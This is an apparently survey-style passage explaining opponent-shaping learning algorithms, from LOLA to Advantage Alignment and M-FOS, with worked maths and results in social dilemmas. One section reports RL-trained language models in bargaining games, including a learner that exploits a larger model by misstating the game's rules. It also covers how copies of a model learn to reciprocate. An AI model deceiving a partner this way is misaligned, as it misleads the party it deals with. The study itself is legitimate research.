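The LOLA pairs achieved most of the gain available from mutual cooperation, while the naive pairs achieved almost none. Sampling made LOLA less reliable, as the wider spread of rewards shows.

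The tit-for-tat column cannot be the share of runs in which the agents learned tit-for-tat, though Foerster and colleagues describe it only as the probability that the agents play tit-for-tat, which could be read that way. If a fifth of the naive pairs had learned tit-for-tat, those pairs would have earned about −1 each, the average would have been near −1.8, and the runs would have differed widely. With sampled gradients, the naive pairs averaged −1.98 with no measurable spread.

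The figures fit better if the column gives the share of a policy's five situations in which both players move as tit-for-tat would. Two constant defectors do so in only one of the five, after mutual defection, which gives exactly 20%. On the same count, two unconditional cooperators would score 40%, two grim-trigger players 60% and two tit-for-tat players 100%. If this reading is right, the naive agents' 20% reflects no reciprocity, and LOLA's 81% reflects close but imperfect agreement with tit-for-tat. The plotted policies support this reading, since naive agents defected in every situation, while most LOLA agents cooperated at the start and after the co-player had cooperated.

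Foerster and colleagues then paired agents with different learning rules, using exact gradients and a step size of 0.5. They included second-order LOLA, which predicts that its co-player will take a LOLA step instead of a naive one. The first number in each cell is the row agent's reward per step.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
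| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its opponent is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. When a LOLA agent meets a naive learner, both score above the −2 of mutual defection, the LOLA agent by 0.72 and the naive learner by 0.46. This is a mild form of the extortion that emerged in the small repeated game at low look-ahead rates.

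Second-order LOLA brings no further advantage. Against a LOLA agent it earns −1.17, less than the −1.04 that plain LOLA earns, and Foerster and colleagues take this as a sign that agents would not be drawn into predicting each other at ever higher orders. Their evidence covers three gradient-based rules at one step size, and model-free opponent shaping, a later method, did learn to exploit LOLA agents. In a separate tournament against four older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average return in the dilemma. (They also tested LOLA on matching pennies, a game of pure conflict.)

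### Results in the Coin Game

The Coin Game tested whether the sampled version works with neural networks. Each agent was a small recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier moves, and each update used 4,000 episodes. Over ten runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share was about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's weights.

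Inferring the co-player's weights lowered the share of coins taken in the right colour from 80% to 60%, which removed about two thirds of the benefit per coin. A pair gains 1 point for every coin and loses 2 for each one of the wrong colour, so if a share f of its coins are the right colour, it earns 1 − 2(1 − f) = 2f − 1 points per coin. That is 0 for indiscriminate play, 0.6 at 80% and 0.2 at 60%.

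These figures are only indirect evidence of reciprocity, because Foerster and colleagues paired each agent with another of the same kind. The evidence is stronger in the repeated dilemma, where the five probabilities can be read directly.

### The same prediction with a stop-gradient

Foerster and colleagues wrote that differentiating through the co-player's learning step is crucial for tit-for-tat to emerge. They did not test this claim by comparing LOLA with a method that predicts the step without differentiating through it, although Zhang and Lesser had already proposed one in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010). In that method, each player follows its gradient, computed at the co-player's predicted strategy rather than the current one.

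Zhang and Lesser wanted to make learning stable. In some games, two players who follow their own gradients circle an equilibrium without reaching it, but they spiral into it if they predict each other's learning steps. Zhang and Lesser proved that, in any game with two players and two actions, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the forecast does not look too far ahead. This holds even if only one player predicts and the other follows the ordinary gradient. The players repeat the game, but each adjusts only a single probability, so they cannot reciprocate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem therefore guarantees mutual defection.

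Letcher and colleagues named this method LookAhead and wrote it as LOLA with a stop-gradient on the co-player's predicted step. Their justification is that the co-player cannot see agent 1's new weights until its next update, so its current step cannot depend on them. Agent 1 still evaluates its return at w2 + Δw2, which keeps the anticipation term, but the stop-gradient removes the shaping term.

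They then trained pairs of agents that remembered one round of the repeated dilemma, with γ = 0.96 and a step size of 1. All agents started with policies scattered around a 50% chance of cooperating. Over 300 runs, LOLA pairs ended close to the mutual-cooperation payoff and mostly played tit-for-tat. LookAhead pairs mostly defected, as did naive learners and agents using two other methods designed for stable convergence.

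Together with the original LOLA experiment, this covers every combination of the two added terms. The table also gives the slope in t from the worked example.

| Method | Anticipation term | Shaping term | Slope in t | Result in the repeated dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | No | No | −0.50 | Defection |
| LookAhead | Yes | No | −0.74 | Mostly defection |
| LOLA as first published | No | Yes | +0.46 | Mostly tit-for-tat |
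| LOLA with all three terms | Yes | Yes | +0.22 | Mostly tit-for-tat |

In this setting, reciprocity came from the shaping term, not from predicting the co-player. In the small game, LookAhead's slope in t is −(q + Δq), the negative of the probability that agent 2 will cooperate after its step. A better forecast changes the size of this slope but never makes it positive, so prediction alone could not produce reciprocity.

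The result depends partly on the agents' starting policies. A LookAhead agent could still have learned to cooperate with an established tit-for-tat player, but on average the starting policies had no reciprocity for it to respond to.

Starting as reciprocators may not be enough to keep naive learners cooperating either. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) studied a single-round dilemma in which each agent can predict the other's move and respond to it, much as tit-for-tat responds to the last move. Both agents started with about a 95% chance of predicting the co-player's move and about a 95% chance of cooperating when they predicted cooperation. Two naive learners cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Each had drifted towards unconditional cooperation, as a naive learner does against tit-for-tat, and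 this gave the other less reason to keep cooperating. Two LOLA agents with the same start stayed cooperative for all 1,000 steps.

### Deeper prediction and larger look-ahead rates

LookAhead forecasts a naive step by the co-player. In competitive gradient descent, a method by Schäfer and Anandkumar, each agent instead predicts a step that already allows for the other's prediction, and so on. Schäfer and Anandkumar believed that the method reproduced LOLA at every order of mutual prediction, but Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that it reproduces LookAhead, with a stop-gradient at every level. In the *COLA* experiments, this more elaborate forecast still led to mutual defection, even at a high look-ahead rate.

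COLA keeps the shaping term and trains a network to find consistent updates, in which each agent's update is correct given the other's actual update. At a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA agents learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as they would have under full cooperation.

As in the small repeated game, the shaping term produces cooperation only if the look-ahead rate is high enough. When Willi and colleagues set the look-ahead rate to 0.03, every method they tried ended in defection. Hutter varied the rate from 0.1 to 100 in a repeated dilemma with γ at 0.99 and kept the agents' actual learning rate at 1. Cooperation was the most likely outcome at look-ahead rates between about 1 and 10. LOLA agents are practically naive learners at very low rates, and at very high rates they extrapolate the co-player's current gradient far beyond the region where it is accurate.

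### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues devised a game in which shaping harms both agents. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push the pedals with forces x and y, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. Their payoffs are

J1 = 2x − (x + y)² and J2 = 2y − (x + y)².

Each rider prefers to push forwards, but both lose if their forces do not cancel. The sum of their forces is S = x + y. The slope of a naive learner's payoff with respect to its own force is 2 − 2S, so two naive learners stop changing their forces wherever S = 1. Their payoffs then average S − S² = 0.

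A LOLA agent predicts that its co-player's force will change by 2η(1 − S). Each extra unit of x lowers this step by 2η, and each unit of force the co-player gives up is worth 2S to the agent, so the shaping term is 4ηS. This term is still positive at S = 1, where the naive and anticipation terms are both zero, so each rider pushes harder, expecting the other to yield. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

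Adding the three terms and setting the sum to zero gives the point where two LOLA agents stop:

S = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η).

At η = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average payoff is 4/3 − 16/9 = −4/9. In 300 runs at that rate, LOLA pairs lost 4/9 on average, which matches the formula. The resting point moves further away as η rises and goes to infinity as η approaches 1/4. Dropping the anticipation term, as in the original LOLA rule, only reduces the loss to about 0.31.

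Each LOLA agent assumes the other is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. Willi and colleagues showed that correcting this assumption, which researchers had suspected of causing the failure, is not enough to prevent it. At a look-ahead rate of 1, one pair of mutually consistent updates changes each rider's force by −2(S + 1), which is −4 at S = 1, so these agents also leave the points where naive learners come to rest. Influence on the co-player can thus move agents away from a stable outcome even when each predicts the other correctly.

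### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues wanted LOLA's reciprocity without its behaviour on the tandem. Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping, uses a partial stop-gradient, which leaves the value of the predicted step unchanged but lets through only a fraction p of its derivative. The update becomes

LookAhead's update + p × (shaping term).

The method is LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA with all three terms at p = 1. At every step, it computes one limit on p from each of two criteria and sets p to the smaller.

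The alignment criterion keeps the update from working against LookAhead's. If the shaping term and LookAhead's update point in broadly the same direction, the limit is 1. Otherwise, the criterion shrinks the shaping term until it cancels no more than a fraction a of LookAhead's progress, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The stability criterion applies close to a resting point of ordinary learning, where the agents' naive gradients are small. Once the combined length of those gradients falls below a second constant, b, the limit becomes the square of that length, so the shaping term fades to nothing as the agents approach the resting point.

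Both criteria matter on the tandem. Take η = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, the values that Letcher and colleagues used.

| | At S = 4/3 | At S = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LookAhead's slope | −0.53 | −0.16 |
| Full shaping term | +0.53 | +0.44 |
| Slope under LOLA | 0 | +0.28 |
| Criterion that sets p | Alignment | Stability |
| p | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Slope under Stable Opponent Shaping | −0.27 | −0.12 |

Two LOLA agents would stay at S = 4/3, but Stable Opponent Shaping's alignment criterion halves the shaping term there, so the riders reduce S. At S = 1.1, LOLA would increase S again, while the stability criterion nearly removes the shaping term and lets the riders settle at S = 1. In the 300 tandem runs, Stable Opponent Shaping averaged a loss of 0 against LOLA's 4/9, which only matches the result of naive learning. The best joint outcome is at S = 1/2, where the riders would average a loss of −1/4.

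Letcher and colleagues proved that, for small enough learning rates, the method can settle only at points where every agent's naive gradient is zero. It also converges to any stable point of this kind if it starts nearby, whereas LOLA has neither guarantee.

Over 300 runs of the repeated dilemma, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) learned policies and earned payoffs almost identical to LOLA's, although its updates must stay aligned with those of LookAhead, which defects. The alignment requirement applies to the update as a whole, so a single weight can still move against LookAhead. In the small repeated game at t = q = 0.5 and η = 0.3, LookAhead's slopes for agent 1 are −1 in unconditional cooperation and −0.5 in reciprocity. The shaping term adds 0.9 to the reciprocity slope only, raising it to 0.4. With a = 0.5, agent 1 can use the full shaping term, so reciprocity rises while unconditional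 cooperation falls. The choice of b also matters, because mutual defection is a stable resting point and learning could settle there if the shaping term faded too early. Letcher and colleagues therefore set b to only 0.1 in the repeated dilemma.

Hutter considers an ultimatum game in which a proposer offers to split 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2, and a responder with a single weight accepts or rejects the unfair offer. Accepting 2 dollars always beats getting nothing, so the responder's naive and LookAhead slopes both point towards acceptance. Under its alignment condition, Stable Opponent Shaping cannot reverse the sign of a single slope, so it can never teach the responder to refuse. A LOLA responder with a large enough look-ahead rate sometimes does learn to refuse, which gives the proposer a reason to offer the fair split.

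An agent that limits its shaping term can also be exploited by a co-player that does not. When Hutter paired the two methods on the tandem, the LOLA agent exploited the agent using Stable Opponent Shaping. A LOLA agent paired with a LookAhead agent shows how this can happen. At η = 0.1 and with equal step sizes, S settles at 8/7, but the individual forces keep changing. The LOLA agent pushes a little harder at every step and the LookAhead agent gives way by the same amount, so the LOLA agent's payoff keeps rising at the other's expense. LOLA's assumption that the co-player will yield is correct here, though it hurts both agents when two LOLA agents are paired. Hutter points out that two people choosing a method for their agents would face a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better if both choose Stable Opponent Shaping than if both choose LOLA, yet each does better with LOLA whatever the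 other chooses.

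## Making the shaping term work in neural networks and language models

Differentiating through a co-player's learning step does not reliably produce reciprocity either. LOLA found tit-for-tat when each policy was a table of five probabilities, but Zhao and colleagues found that it often ends in mutual defection in the same game when the policies are neural networks. LOLA has two weaknesses. The first is that it assumes the co-player will take a naive learning step, even when the co-player is also shaping. The second, which seems more damaging on the evidence so far, is that its updates depend on how the weights encode the policy. COLA corrects the first weakness and POLA corrects the second. LOQA and Advantage Alignment do not simulate the co-player's learning.

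### Making the two agents' predictions agree

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive step. The obvious fix is to predict a LOLA step instead, then a step that accounts for that prediction, and so on. Willi and colleagues showed that this series does not always converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, naive learners stop changing their force at S = 1. At that point, a LOLA agent changes its force by 4, and agents of the next two orders change theirs by 12 and 28.

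Willi and colleagues therefore wrote down what it would mean for both predictions to be right. Let f1 and f2 be the changes that the two agents make to their weights, each of which depends on both agents' current weights. The pair is consistent if, whatever those weights are,

f1 = η∇₁[J1(w1, w2 + f2)] and f2 = η∇₂[J2(w1 + f1, w2)].

Each agent then follows the gradient of the return it will get after the co-player's actual update. Since f2 depends on w1, the gradient also passes through f2, so the shaping term remains.

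COLA looks for such a pair of update functions with two neural networks, each of which takes both agents' weights as input and outputs one agent's update. During training, COLA samples the agents' weights at random and reduces the gap between the two sides of each equation. The trained networks then supply the updates for two agents learning the game. COLA needs only second derivatives, while each further order of LOLA needs a higher-order derivative.

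This made the updates far more consistent at high look-ahead rates. In the repeated dilemma at a rate of 1, the average gap was about 1 for COLA and 381 for fourth-order LOLA. At a rate of 0.03, plain LOLA had the smaller gap, 0.002 compared with 0.16 for COLA, because LOLA's assumption does little harm when the predicted step is tiny. COLA was also the only method tested that consistently reached the fair split in the ultimatum game at a high look-ahead rate. Whether COLA learns reciprocity is less clear. Willi and colleagues write in their introduction that it does not find tit-for-tat, but their results include the noisy version described earlier.

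Consistency does not solve the problem in the tandem game. As noted earlier, one consistent pair at a look-ahead rate of 1 drives the riders away from the points where naive learners settle. But the consistency condition can have several solutions, and another pair changes each rider's force by 1 − S/2, which takes the riders to S = 2 in a single step. If both riders use the same linear function of S, solving the condition for other look-ahead rates η always gives one pair that converges, with an average loss of exactly 2η. At η = 0.1 the loss is 0.2, less than half of LOLA's 4/9. At η = 0.8 the consistent pair still converges, though with a loss of 1.6, while LOLA breaks down at 1/4. Naive learners that take steps of size η settle at zero loss if η is below 1/2, but above that they diverge too.

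COLA also requires the co-player's weights and payoff function, and Willi and colleagues tested it only on games with a handful of weights per agent. COLA's update network takes every weight of both agents as input, so it would be much harder to train if the agents were large neural networks.

### The same policy with different weights

In the small repeated game, the way a policy was encoded changed the look-ahead rate needed for reciprocity. Zhao and colleagues found that the encoding can also change which outcome LOLA reaches. They gave two neural networks of the same architecture different weights that produced the same policy, and a single LOLA update left the networks with very different policies.

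Zhao and colleagues' clearest example uses no neural network. In the usual table, each of five weights sets the log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, in one situation. They changed the basis. One weight still set the log-odds for the situation in which the agent had cooperated and the co-player defected. In each of the other four situations, the log-odds became that situation's own weight minus twice that first weight. Every policy is still available, but different weights produce it.

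Gradient steps, however, differ between the two sets of weights. Suppose the return falls by 1 for each unit increase in the log-odds of cooperating in any of the five situations. With the usual weights, a step of size 1 lowers every log-odds by 1. With the new weights, the return has a slope of −1 + 2 × 4 = 7 in the shared weight, because raising that weight by 1 lowers each of the other four log-odds by 2. The step therefore raises the log-odds of cooperating after being exploited by 7 and lowers each of the others by 1 + 2 × 7 = 15.

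LOLA never found tit-for-tat with these weights. Its agents ended up with the same odd pattern, almost always cooperating after being exploited and almost never otherwise. The table gives the average probability of cooperation over 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to those used so far. The first letter is the agent's own last move.

| Method and encoding | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
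|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, usual table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, usual table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, changed basis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| POLA, usual table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| POLA, changed basis | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

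Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, is less exact than LOLA on the usual table, but its results worsen much less when the encoding changes. With a neural network, it learns to reciprocate with some forgiveness, cooperating 45% of the time after being exploited. These results use the best settings found for each method, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain LOLA's failures.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the benefit that cooperating gives the co-player, which is usually twice the cost to the cooperator. After mutual cooperation, LOLA with neural networks cooperated 3% of the time when the benefit was about 1.2 times the cost, and 97% of the time when it was four times the cost. POLA with neural networks cooperated then at least 99% of the time at every benefit level.

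### How POLA removes the dependence

A gradient step is the solution to a small optimisation problem. The agent approximates its return as a linear function of its weights, subtracts a penalty for the squared distance the weights move, and picks the weights that maximise the result. With slope g and penalty d²/(2λ) for a move of d, the best move is d = λg, an ordinary gradient step with step size λ. The penalty measures distance between weights, so two encodings of the same policy lead to different steps.

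POLA measures distance between policies instead. Agent 1 chooses the new weights w1′ that maximise

J1(w1′, w2′) − β_out D(old policy 1, new policy 1),

where w2′ is the response it expects from its co-player, namely the weights that maximise

J2(w1′, w2′) − β_in D(old policy 2, new policy 2).

D measures how much the action probabilities have changed; Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over situations. The outer penalty keeps agent 1 close to its present behaviour. The inner penalty limits how much agent 1 expects the co-player to change, so a small β_in acts like a high look-ahead rate.

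Zhao and colleagues proved that if each problem has a unique solution, agents that start with the same policies end the update with the same policies, whatever weights encode them. This is because the returns and penalties depend only on what the agents do, so changing the encoding doesn't change either problem. LOLA is the special case that replaces both returns with linear approximations and both penalties with distances between weights.

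The two problems can rarely be solved exactly. For the one-step dilemma, Zhao and colleagues kept LOLA's single gradient step for the co-player and solved only agent 1's problem, by repeated small steps. This is why the results in the table still vary somewhat with the encoding. For larger games, they approximated the solutions to both problems by taking a fixed number of gradient steps, with gradients estimated from sampled play. As in LOLA, the derivative still passes through the co-player's predicted update, which may now consist of several steps.

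In the full-history dilemma, this version trains recurrent networks that see every earlier move. Over ten runs, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other, while LOLA agents sometimes cooperated but often learned to defect permanently. The POLA agents' cooperation was conditional, since they defected with high probability against a program that always defects.

In the Coin Game, POLA agents again came close to the best joint score, a third of a point per step each, and avoided exploitation by a program that always takes the nearest coin. LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. This contradicts the original LOLA result, in which agents mostly picked up coins of their own colour. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because Zhao and colleagues used larger networks, shorter episodes and a different gradient estimator. They also fixed errors in the original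 program, including one that gave every tie to the red agent, and say these errors make the original figures impossible to reproduce.

Independence from how a policy is encoded helps most when an agent has to infer its co-player's policy from observed moves, because many sets of weights fit the same behaviour. In the one-step dilemma, LOLA agents that modelled the co-player in a changed basis cooperated on the first move 8% of the time, compared with 85% for POLA agents. In the full-history dilemma, POLA agents that inferred the co-player's policy did about as well as those with direct access to it, and in the Coin Game they did slightly worse.

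All this takes a lot of simulation. In the full-history dilemma, one complete POLA update used 200 outer steps, each needing three batches of 2,000 games, for a total of 1.2 million games. One Coin Game run took about a day on one graphics processor. More inner steps would bring the method closer to its ideal form, but they need more memory, which forces smaller and noisier batches.

### Shaping through the co-player's action values

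LOQA models the co-player's policy from the co-player's expected returns, which the agent can influence, instead of simulating the co-player's learning. Aghajohari and colleagues make the modelled probability of each action proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return the co-player can expect after taking that action.

The small repeated game shows why this favours reciprocity. If agent 1 reciprocates a cooperative move with probability t, cooperating is worth 2t − 1 more to agent 2 than defecting. Multiply Q by a constant β that sets how sharply agent 2 responds to differences in value. Agent 2's modelled probability of cooperating is then

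q = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2t − 1))).

Each unit of t raises q by 2βq(1 − q), and each unit of q is worth 2 − t to agent 1. At t = 0.5 the model gives q = 0.5, and agent 1's slope in t is

−0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5β = −0.5 + 0.75β.

Reciprocity grows when β exceeds 2/3, so β has the same role as the look-ahead rate in LOLA. LOQA uses β = 1, which gives a slope of +0.25. As in LOLA, the shaping term does not support unconditional cooperation. A stop-gradient on the modelled probabilities would return the slope to −0.5.

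The agent uses the games it has already played to estimate how its weights affect Q. It adjusts the log-probabilities of its own later moves according to the rewards they brought the co-player. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy gradient. LOQA learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the one-step dilemma, though with probabilities short of 0 and 1. Aghajohari and colleagues think this is partly because, once almost every game consists of mutual cooperation, the agents see few defections and become less likely to retaliate.

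In the standard Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.30 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. They lost 0.05 per step against a program that always defects. POLA lost 0.03 against that program but needed about 8 hours of training, compared with about 2 for LOQA. The difference between the methods grew on larger boards, where retaliating for a stolen coin takes more moves. Aghajohari and colleagues set a demanding threshold for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation, and trained three runs of each method. All three LOQA runs passed on boards up to six squares wide, and two passed on the board seven squares wide. No POLA run passed on a board more than three squares wide.

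In the LOQA experiments, a single network trained against current and stored earlier versions of itself. With two separate networks, the agents cooperated slightly less with each other but still learned reciprocity, so LOQA does not depend on shared weights.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA until the derivative through the co-player disappeared from the update. Where an ordinary policy gradient multiplies the log-probability of each move by its advantage, Advantage Alignment changes only this multiplier. For agent 1 at time t, it becomes

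A1ₜ + βγ × (sum over earlier k of γ^(t−k) A1ₖ) × A2ₜ,

where A1 and A2 are the two agents' advantages. The first part is the usual one. The second multiplies how well agent 1 has been doing so far by how good the present moment is for agent 2.

The product comes from LOQA's shaping term. Suppose agent 2 made a move in round k that was good for agent 1, so that A1ₖ is positive. Agent 1 benefits if that move becomes more valuable to agent 2, which it can arrange only by treating agent 2 well in later rounds. The derivative of agent 2's action value therefore consists of agent 1's later log-probabilities, each multiplied by agent 2's advantage at that time. Collecting the terms for one of agent 1's moves gives the formula. If past rounds have gone well for agent 1, the term reinforces moves that help agent 2 and discourages moves that hurt it, and if they have gone badly, both effects reverse.

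A two-round game shows the effect when both players start by choosing at random, there is no discounting and β is 1. If agent 1 cooperates instead of defecting in the second round, it loses one point and raises agent 2's advantage by 2. Cooperating therefore earns −1 + 2A1 more credit than defecting, where A1 is agent 1's advantage in the first round.

| First round (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1's advantage | Credit for cooperating next |
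|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | +1.5 | +2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1.5 | −4 |
| Defect, defect | −0.5 | −2 |

Averaged over agent 1's own first move, the credit is +1 after agent 2 cooperates and −3 after it defects, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate. Without the added term, the credit is −1 in every row. The formula counts everything that has gone well for the agent, including what it gained by defecting, so the push towards cooperation is, oddly, strongest after the agent has exploited its co-player. After mutual cooperation, at β = 1, the push only just offsets what the agent loses by cooperating.

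This update no longer differentiates through the co-player. Its only gradients are those of agent 1's own log-probabilities, and the co-player enters only as a number. Adding an explicit stop-gradient on the co-player's policy, weights or learning step would therefore change nothing, although it would have removed the shaping term from the earlier method on which this one is based.

| Method | What the agent differentiates | What it needs from the co-player | How to remove the shaping term |
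|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, COLA | One learning step | Weights and rewards | Stop-gradient on the step |
| POLA | One or more learning steps | Weights or a fitted model, and rewards | Stop-gradient on the steps |
| LOQA | Action probabilities modelled from returns | Rewards and action values | Stop-gradient on the modelled probabilities |
| Advantage Alignment | Only its own policy | Advantages | Leave the co-player's advantages out of the credit |

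Duque and colleagues argue that all these methods work by the same mechanism. They proved that LOQA's shaping term equals theirs up to a scaling factor, and that LOLA's also consists of products of the two agents' advantages. The LOLA proof assumes that each action probability has its own independent direction in weight space. Tables of probabilities nearly satisfy this assumption, but neural networks do not. LOLA's trouble with neural networks is a reason not to treat the methods as interchangeable in practice.

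They also proved that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because every action an agent takes there has zero advantage. The term therefore doesn't push two agents out of a good equilibrium. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so once both agents are certain to defect, the term can't help them return to cooperation.

In the repeated dilemma, agents with full memory learned policies close to tit-for-tat over ten runs. In a bargaining game with continuous offers, ordinary agents claimed every item and took advantage of agents trained on the sum of rewards. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and were not exploited by a program that always claims everything. The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents see only part of an orchard and apples stop growing back where too many have been picked. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained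 exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63, against 0.94 for the best alternative. Duque and colleagues evaluated only the best of ten trained agents, so this score shows what the method can achieve but leaves its reliability unknown.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two players, which adds up the products for all the co-players. An agent's own past success multiplies the present advantage of every other agent in the same way, so an agent that one co-player has cheated gets credit for hurting any of them. To single out the cheat, it would have to learn the distinction in some other way.

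### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start out with a good deal of human cooperative behaviour, which might make shaping less necessary if that behaviour survives reinforcement learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, on three games of ten rounds each.

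One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which the prompts called the moves A and B to keep the models from recognising the game. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, and both know what each item is worth to each player. Each states how much it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their claims. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, and each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange a message before making their claims, and see each other's hands afterwards.

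In Trust-and-Split, two players who always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 or 5 depending on the hand, for an average of 27.5. They would each average 50 if the coins always went to the player who values them more.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO made every model greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than the greedy payoff, but their earnings gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins. The models could remember earlier rounds, so they could have reciprocated, but they did not learn to do so through independent learning.

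Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with an unconditional cooperator, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. The table shows average rewards per round in the other two games, listing the first-named player's reward first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
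|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The agents lost little to greedy players and earned much more with each other than greedy players did. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, so they did not simply play fair with anyone who played fair. In each of these games, two of the eight runs between two Advantage Alignment agents ended at the greedy payoff, which lowered the averages. The other six runs averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm, where the maximum is about 128, and about 46 in Trust-and-Split.

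Instructions did not achieve the same thing. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two games of division.

Piche and colleagues also trained a new learner against a fixed partner in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the learner began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. One tactic was to misstate which hand beats which, which the larger model accepted. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no way to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate. It used ordinary GRPO, so it learned this as a naive learner does against tit-for-tat.

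### Whether the language models shared weights

The players shared weights for much of this training. Piche and colleagues trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and used it for both players. In the ordinary GRPO runs, each agent always played against a current copy of itself. With Advantage Alignment, it played against a current copy in half the games and an earlier version in the rest.

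Neither procedure included the shared-weight term, since each player's credit multiplies only the log-probabilities of the words that player produced. GRPO's group average does not reintroduce the term, because the group consists of separate games that started from the same random conditions.

When Piche and colleagues set β to 0 and kept the rest of the procedure, including the earlier versions, all three runs in each game became greedy. This is the comparison that isolates the cause, because it changes only β.

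| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| β = 0 | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group average | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Copies that shared weights defected without the alignment term but cooperated with it, although no gradient passed between them in either case. Cooperation also emerged in two of the three games when the co-player was always an exact current copy. In the third, Split No-Comm, training collapsed into greed unless earlier versions were also used as co-players. These results are average rewards, which alone cannot show that cooperation was conditional, but the full method's results against greedy players can.

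Ordinary training code never multiplies one agent's past advantages by another's present advantage, so this form of shaping has to be added deliberately, and it needs the co-player's rewards during training. A designer who wants to prevent reciprocity between copies can therefore remove this shaping by withholding those rewards, but not by cutting gradients. Once trained, the agents keep reciprocating without access to each other's rewards.

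The method is still sensitive to the choice of β and model. Piche and colleagues had to choose a different β for each game, from 0.5 to 2. If β was too small, the agents learned greedily as usual, and if it was too large, they could raise the alignment term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. In the runs that failed, the probabilities computed during training diverged from those used to generate text, and the models' language degraded. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output.

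## Shaping a co-player without differentiating through it

Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's advantages, which a designer can withhold. Other methods instead use the reward an agent earns after its co-player has learned, and a stop-gradient cannot remove that reward. These methods depend on the credit horizon, which is how long after a move a reward can arrive and still be credited to that move in training. If the horizon extends past the co-player's next update, the agent can learn by ordinary trial and error how to steer that update.

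### A whole episode as a single move

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that turns shaping into a standard reinforcement learning problem by treating each episode as one move in a larger game, the meta-game.

| | Repeated dilemma | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A round | An episode of the repeated dilemma |
| State | Both players' last moves | Both players' policies in the last episode |
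| Action | Cooperate or defect | The agent's policy for the next episode |
| Reward | The payoff from the round | The agent's return from the episode |

A neural network called the meta-policy chooses the actions in the meta-game. Each meta-episode begins with a new co-player and random policies for both players. The players play an episode, and the co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule. Meanwhile, the meta-policy takes the two policies just played as input and outputs the agent's next one. After 100 such steps, training adjusts the meta-policy's weights to increase the agent's total return over the meta-episode.

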